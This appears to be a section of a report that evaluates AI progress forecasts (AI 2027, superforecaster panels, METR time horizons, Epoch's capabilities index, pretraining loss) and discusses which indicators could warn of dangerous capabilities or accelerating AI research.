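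Some members of a panel can also be nearly right when its median is far off. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030, far above the panel's median. The institute plans to look at its most accurate members' views on other questions.

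### Extending a trend

Extrapolation has done reasonably well over short periods, but it misses changes in the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the Epoch index, tested it by taking the trend in the best models' scores up to September 2024 and extending it by a year. The resulting forecast was slightly too low. They chose that date because reasoning models were about to appear, which made it about the hardest possible test.

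In the full record, the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. If a forecaster missed a change of that size, the forecast would be 0.34 units too low after one year, or about six months behind at the faster rate, and about a year behind after two years.

A backtest is also easier than a real forecast. The index did not exist in September 2024, so nobody could have used it to make this prediction then.

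CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compared models with METR's curve, in which the length of tasks that AI agents can complete (their time horizon) doubles every seven months. Four of the models, from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, reached their time horizons one to three months earlier than the curve predicted, a small error for most planning.

The error soon grew. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. If the horizon had then doubled every seven months, it would have reached 12 hours around the start of 2027, but Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Even the low end of that estimate's interval, 5.3 hours, was more than two months ahead of the seven-month trend.

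Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, were too high. Respondents to a survey expected the best score at the end of 2025 to be 88%, but it was 81%. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score by then was 74.5%.

AI progress has at times been faster than Ryan Greenblatt expected and at times slower. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he recalls thinking there were fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of that, so he lowered the probability he gave to AI fully automating AI research before 2028.

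Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 appears to have been too low. Mowshowitz reports that he expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times, whereas METR later estimated a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, mostly due to AI. But the low end of METR's range was 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that 30% increase, it sped up research by about 1.24 times, which is within Greenblatt's range.

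### AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because its scenario includes numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found in February that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months. In July, with more data, they raised the figure to 75%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70% to 90% in August.

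These grades depend on the graders' method. The February figure averages over categories of prediction, while averaging over individual predictions gives 75%. The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in the project's central model, but only 0.66 times the pace in the project's published graph, which contained an error. For the August grade, the project removed older predictions, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025. The SWE-bench forecast had been a clear miss, so removing it may account for part of the improvement.

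Revenue grew faster than in the scenario, where the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then. In the scenario, China consolidates its AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power in mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. The scenario also looks much too fast compared with Naam's figures for work inside OpenAI and Google.

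Progress has run somewhat behind the AI 2027 scenario, roughly as its team expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, but that his median was already 2028. Others on the team had later medians, and the post suggests treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with about a 20% chance of faster progress.

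The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* pointed out that some newspapers exaggerated such shifts by comparing the old most likely date with a new median.

In August 2026 Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress on the team, gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate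 all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which the forecasters calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They could not confidently explain why the model had been wrong. Either the model was badly mistaken about the near future, or METR's estimate is too high, or both.

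Their simpler methods and a version of the model adjusted to fit METR's estimate give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods depend on data from one company, Anthropic, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that people are changing their forecasts too quickly. He argues that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and cannot show whether AI would then surpass people in other fields, where a lack of data may hold it back.

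### Few questions and selective memory

Forecasts about AI are rarely independent of each other. The superforecasters' probabilities for the four tests in the 2022 tournament imply that the chance of all four results was about 0.003% if the tests were independent. The chance could be as high as 2.3% if the same general improvement in AI drove all four. Most scored AI forecasts come from the same few years of fast progress, so they are poor evidence of how well the forecasters would do in a slowdown.

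People also tend to remember the boldest predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records the most prominent public ones. Of the five settled by September 2026, only the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal came true. The four failed forecasts were that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

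AI predictions appear too high in the ledger alone but too low in the panels. Todd found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

Vague wording adds to the disagreement. The ledger marks the prediction about agents joining the workforce as a failure, but Lifland and Kokotajlo judged a similar passage in *AI 2027*, about coding AIs that work more like employees, to be fairly accurate.

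The answers to some questions also depend on opinion. The expert panel's question about artificial general intelligence resolves when more than half of the panel's members agree that such AI exists. Another question was what percentage of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of progress in 2030, not how likely each one was. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics pointed out an error related to this wording.

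The most serious gap is dangerous capabilities. The scored forecasts described so far cover test results, task lengths, revenue and the speed of research, but not when a model could break into a well-defended network or help a novice make a pathogen.

The closest thing to a scored forecast of a dangerous capability is the outside experts' forecast for the 2025 biology trial, which was far too high. But it covered one small experiment, and the experts also overestimated how well novices would do without AI. In cybersecurity, AISI expected Zero Energy to last longer than it did, but it published no date or probability to score.

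The speed-up in AI research is a partial exception, because Anthropic's safety policy treats dramatic acceleration as a threshold for concern. If METR's central estimate is right, the forecasts of this speed-up from Greenblatt and from the AI Futures Project's model were both too low.

In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, if AI achieved certain test results. Such forecasts are more useful to a government than predicted test scores, but nobody can check their accuracy until AI achieves those results.

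### Trip wires or continuing assessment

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, drafted largely by language models under the direction of researchers at the policy institute RAND, recommends using forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for, without relying on any particular date. It describes trends in compute and investment as more robust signals than predictions of when advanced AI will arrive. It also proposes monitoring five areas, each tied to a question that forecasters disagree about or that matters for security.

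| What to monitor | Question it bears on |
|---|---|
| Reasoning tests that memorised answers don't help with | Are current methods sufficient? |
| AI's share of AI research | Will AI speed up its own development? |
| Productivity and depth of adoption | How quickly will capability change the economy? |
| Training costs and the gains from more compute | Are the returns to scale falling? |
| Tests relevant to national security | Can models carry out operations, or only describe them? |

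RAND wants governments to set concrete triggers for reconsidering their assumptions, such as an AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or the automation of more than 50% of AI research. Neither had clearly happened as of the latest public figures. According to those figures, the best models could complete tasks that take about a working week, and AI led 26% of Anthropic's research work in August.

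RAND warns against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, people dispute what a result means, and the best response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. AI has already passed professional examinations and scored near the maximum on tests meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. RAND's own table of indicators supports the case for continuing assessment. Early in 2026, the table described models as having limited ability to carry out complex operations alone in areas such as cybersecurity. By December, two models had repeatedly taken over a hardened test network.

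The 38% false-alarm rate of Ho and colleagues' method is another reason for caution. If two independent indicators each had that rate, requiring both to signal an acceleration would reduce false alarms to about 14%. But if each detected 90% of real accelerations, the pair would detect only 81%. Indicators that share benchmarks or models would produce false alarms together, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

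Continuing assessment has a weakness too, because officials who can reinterpret every result can always decide to wait. This matters most for dangerous capabilities, where RAND itself says that security measures should be set before a model's release, in response to what it has been shown to do. A government could make the review automatic but leave the response open. If a threshold were crossed, an agency would have to test the model and publish its decision within a month. A false alarm would then take up some staff time but would not stop a company's work.

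## Where the indicators agree and where they conflict

It isn't always reasonable to expect indicators that measure different stages of a model's development to agree, so waiting for two of them to agree may be a mistake. OpenAI's pretraining loss, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's measures cover many of the same dates, so it is possible to compare when progress on each one sped up or slowed down.

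| Period | OpenAI's pretraining loss | ECI | METR's measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Almost flat | Rose 90% faster from April | Time horizon grew 40% faster from October |
| From early 2026 | Fell 4 to 10 times as fast | No matching break | No matching break in the MCI, METR's capability index |

### The speed-up of 2024

The figures for 2024 come from Epoch AI. The first percentage refers to points on an index, and the second to doublings of the time horizon. If the horizon had been doubling every seven months, 40% faster growth would mean doubling every five. Both indicators therefore show that progress sped up, but because the percentages are on different scales, they don't necessarily agree on how much.

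The dates also differ. April is five months before the first reasoning models, which Epoch AI considers the probable cause of the acceleration. The fitting method may explain the early date. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the line for reasoning models starts almost 5 points above the line for other models and rises faster. Ho and colleagues' method requires the two lines to meet, so it can't represent that jump and has to start the faster line too early. The line for reasoning models, extended backwards, meets the other line in about February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model came out. An estimated break date can therefore be wrong by half a year even when the break is real.

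In April 2026 Epoch AI tested more carefully whether progress had sped up. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on a programming test called WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to each, including these four, where y is the score and t is time in years:

- y = a + bt, a straight line, on which the speed never changes
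- two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- y = a + be^(ct), on which progress keeps accelerating
- y = a + b ÷ (t₀ − t), which reaches infinity at the date t₀

A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve only to the scores of models released before a cutoff date, beginning with June 2024 for the ECI, and used it to predict the scores of later models. It then added the next model and repeated the process. To compare the curves, it squared each error over the following six months, averaged the squares and took the square root, which penalises a single large error more than several small ones. It also removed data points in turn to check whether a different curve would then perform best.

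The two separate lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models brought a single jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. Some of the accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise rate. The researchers knew by 2026 that reasoning models were important, but a forecaster in mid-2024 would have had no reason to try two separate lines. The test therefore supports this description of the past but doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the break.

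WeirdML V2 was the only measure on which progress did not speed up, and a single straight line fitted its data best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. But the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning training, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in the trend.

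The three measures that agree are not fully independent. The ECI and the mathematics index both include FrontierMath, and all three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics. If benchmark designers responded to reasoning models by writing more tests of long reasoning, progress on several measures could have sped up at the same time partly because the tests had changed.

### Flat loss and rising scores

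Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the ECI scores of OpenAI's best models rose from about 126 to 152, while their pretraining loss hardly changed. Even if GPT-4's true score was at the top of its margin of error and GPT-5.2's at the bottom, the rise would still be 16 points. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses, though their ECI scores are 21 points apart.

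The rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 averages almost 10 points a year. Ivanov estimated that open-weight reasoning models with the same loss improve by 6.9 points a year, or at most about 9. The GPT figure is a little higher, perhaps because it includes the jump when reasoning models first appeared.

In 2025, these two indicators would have led to opposite conclusions about OpenAI. An observer with only the loss curve might have decided that the company had stalled, just as its models were improving faster than before. The indicators don't contradict each other, since loss doesn't reflect anything done after pretraining.

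### Falling loss and steady scores

In 2026 the conflict was the other way round. The change from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of its size. The loss fell by 0.028 and the ECI score rose by about 9 points. If pretraining caused all of that rise and the same ratio held in 2026, the fall of 0.156 a year that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated would have added about 49 points a year. This is probably much too high, because GPT-4.5 also had better training after pretraining. But even a quarter of it, added to the usual 14 points a year, would have nearly doubled the index's rate of increase.

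The ECI shows nothing like this. In Epoch AI's September data, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, when the trend line was at 162.0. No model released in the next two months beat it, although the trend line had risen to 164.5 by mid-August. But the data end before GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-5.5's loss in April was still close to GPT-4.5's, most of the fall in loss came after April, and these scores cover only the start of that fall.

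Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation on 5 December 2026. According to Techkoll, they think models also differ in how efficiently they use longer outputs. One model may get much closer to a solution with every extra page of reasoning, while another repeats itself. Pretraining loss doesn't measure this skill, but models can write at length when tested for the ECI and the MCI, so the skill can raise their scores on both even when loss barely changes. The researchers think the balance between the two sources of improvement has varied among OpenAI's models.

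Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year. In 2025, better prediction might have contributed 1 point and better use of long outputs 13. In 2026, better prediction might have contributed 8 points and better use of long outputs 6. The loss would fall much faster in the second year, but the index would rise at the same rate.

The weakness of this explanation is that it requires one source of progress to slow down at about the time the other speeds up. That could be a coincidence, or OpenAI could have moved staff and computing power back to pretraining. Testers could check the explanation by giving old and new models the same strict limits on output. If it is right, the trend in scores for very short answers should show a break in 2026, and the benefit of longer answers should have grown more slowly than before.

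METR published the explanation as a research note. METR says its notes are unfinished updates that receive less review than its reports and don't necessarily represent the organisation's view.

The index could also have missed a real acceleration. dprkay suggests that scores like the ECI may tend to rise in a straight line because people write new benchmarks in response to the latest models. The ECI's frontier line also follows only the best model from any company, so one company can speed up below it without changing its slope. From Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's best score rose at about 23 points a year, while the best score from any company rose at about 17. Each figure is based on two models, and critics such as nostalgebraist dispute whether AI assistance caused Anthropic's acceleration.

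Part of the break in OpenAI's loss could still have come from a recovery after a stall or from how OpenAI measured the loss.

### The same order at different speeds

Two versions of an indicator can rank models identically and still show different rates of progress. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 100, 110 and 120. If researchers remove some suspect tests and the scores become 100, 104 and 108, the order is the same but measured progress is 60% slower.

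*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures how fast AI prices fall after adjusting for quality. Removing benchmarks that might have leaked into training data left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but changed the estimated yearly fall in price by 0.49 log points, compared with a main estimate of 0.73. A stable ranking is therefore poor evidence that an estimate of the rate of change is sound.

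Zhu's main estimate implies that prices fell by about half in a year, far less than the 13-fold fall that Epoch AI reported, but the two measure different things. Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score, while Zhu built an index from the posted prices of 3,208 models. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens, which offsets the lower price per token.

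Whether a trend appears to break can also depend on the unit of measurement. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so the time horizon of a steadily improving model would appear to jump across that range.

### Too few models with more than one measurement

To find out why two indicators conflict, researchers need both measurements for the same models. Costa tried to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones but found too little information in the public record. The resulting audit covers 62 models and other AI systems up to 12 August 2026. It includes the systems that mattered most for comparing compute with capability, but not every release.

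| | Compute estimate and time horizon | Compute estimate only | Time horizon only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 closed systems | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| 35 open-weight systems | 0 | 35 | 0 |

Only seven systems have both figures. Compute estimates are missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems in the sample, including all those from 2026. A line fitted to the seven would mostly describe older models from companies that disclosed more. Because the gaps aren't random, statistical methods that assume they are would give misleading results.

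The evidence also comes from very few sources. Costa counted 71 quantitative results, of which 52, or 73%, came from METR's time horizon programme. The squares of all the sources' shares add up to 0.542, so the evidence is as concentrated as if it came from 1.85 equally large sources (1 ÷ 0.542). If METR has misjudged how long a task takes people, the error affects many of the 52 results at once. Costa doesn't blame METR for this concentration, but sees a need for other long-running programmes that measure the same models.

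### Joining old and new versions of a test

Long trends often combine several versions of a test. Costa checked whether METR's Time Horizon 1.1 continues version 1.0 by comparing seven models measured on both. The comparison used the linking formula given earlier, new score = a + b × old score. The scores are base-2 logarithms of the horizon, so an increase of one unit means the horizon doubled.

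The slope b was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Two models that were one doubling apart on the old version were about 1.2 doublings apart on the new one. With no change in the models, a horizon that doubled every seven months on the old version would double every 5.8 months on the new one, or every 5.0 to 6.9 months across the interval. The drop from seven to 5.8 months is about 17%, while ErnestScribbler moved the doubling time by less than 10% by varying the human completion times.

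Seven models are too few to be sure. Leaving out one model at a time moved the slope between 1.13 and 1.28. A sample of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a slope of about 1.25, but Costa estimates that detecting a slope of 1.1 would take about 31 models. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for the new version, partly because some older ones were no longer available. METR reports that the new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, but the margin for each model is wide, so the slope could still be 1.2.

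The answer can also depend on how researchers express the scores. Costa compared six models on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with more answer options. In percentage points, gaps between models looked 31% wider on the harder test (a slope of 1.31). On the S-shaped scale that the ECI uses, where a rise from 80% to 90% is as large as a rise from 40% to 60%, the gaps were almost the same on both tests (a slope of 0.98).

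MMLU-Pro also tests somewhat different skills, so even a slope of 1 wouldn't prove that it continues the old test. Costa recommends that benchmark developers plan for each new version by choosing models that cover the whole range of scores and testing them all on both the old and new versions.

### Gaps that close on one measure and grow on another

Indicators can also conflict about whether cheaper models are catching up with the frontier. Fogelson and colleagues compared a developer whose training budget keeps growing with one whose budget stays fixed. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between the two developers on that measure eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't.

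Every measure with a maximum is provably meek if more compute never lowers the score. Benchmark scores are therefore meek, and so is pretraining loss, because it can't fall below its minimum. A measure without a maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is compute adjusted for better chips and methods. The time horizon grows faster than that, so it is mighty.

An example shows where the boundary comes from. Suppose C grows 100-fold a year for the rich developer and 10-fold for the other, and both start at 1. After t years, the base-10 logarithms of C are 2t and t. If performance equals log C, the gap is t and grows every year. If performance equals log(log C), the gap is log(2t) − log(t) = log 2, which is always 0.30.

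Two models can converge on one measure while diverging on another. Suppose a cheap model is right 90% of the time and an expensive one 99%, and these figures later rise to 99% and 99.99%. The gap in accuracy has shrunk from 9 points to about 1, but the cheap model used to make 10 times as many errors as the expensive one and now makes 100 times as many. The difference hardly matters for a single question. On a job of 1,000 independent steps that must all succeed, the expensive model would now succeed about 90% of the time and the cheap one almost never.

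This is a mathematical argument, so it can't show which measure is right for a given danger. For example, attackers with the best model may keep an advantage if defences improve too. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight developers seem to optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, so the ECI may understate how far behind their models are.

### The indicators side by side

Some delays come from the measuring process. METR can't test every model, so it may publish a model's time horizon some time after release or not at all. Epoch AI needs at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an ECI score. It also finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

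In the table's last column, a warning means evidence of a specific dangerous capability, or of a dramatic speed-up in AI research, before serious harm occurred. "Partly" means that the indicator gave some evidence of the danger but could not establish that it was already present.

| Indicator | What it measures | Delay | Main failure | Warning so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and investment | Resources for training and use | Often visible months or years ahead, but companies may never disclose a model's training compute | Better methods reach the same capability with less compute | No |
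| Pretraining loss | How well a model predicts text before later training | Known inside the company during training, seldom published | Leaves out reinforcement learning and inference compute | No |
| Benchmarks | Performance on a fixed set of tasks | Usually around release | Saturation, faulty questions and training aimed at the test | Partly: GPT-6 Astra had full marks on a cyber benchmark before AISI reported its Zero Energy result |
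| ECI and similar indices | General ability across many benchmarks | Until a model has enough benchmark results | Hide differences between skills and inherit faults from the benchmarks | Partly: Anthropic's version rose faster as AI research sped up |
| Time horizon | Length of tasks a model can complete, in human working time | Sometimes well after release | Too few long tasks, and mostly tidy software work | Partly: AISI's cyber horizons grew fast but gave no date for beating a defended network |
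| Studies of real work | Usefulness in a particular job | Usually months | Results go out of date, and the choice of tasks and people affects them | No |
| Incident counts | Harm that victims notice and report | More than two months for the 2026 rise in cyberattacks | Depend on access, motives and reporting as well as capability | Only after attacks had begun |
| Company records | AI's part in a company's own research | Until the company publishes or admits outsiders | Companies choose what to disclose | Partly: they showed AI research speeding up, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
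| Tests for dangerous capabilities | One dangerous skill under set conditions | From before release to more than two months after it | A model may fail because of the test and not for lack of skill | Yes, for cyberattacks |
| Expert forecasts | What experts expect | None, but experts may be slow to notice a change | Few scored questions, and none on when an attack becomes possible | No |
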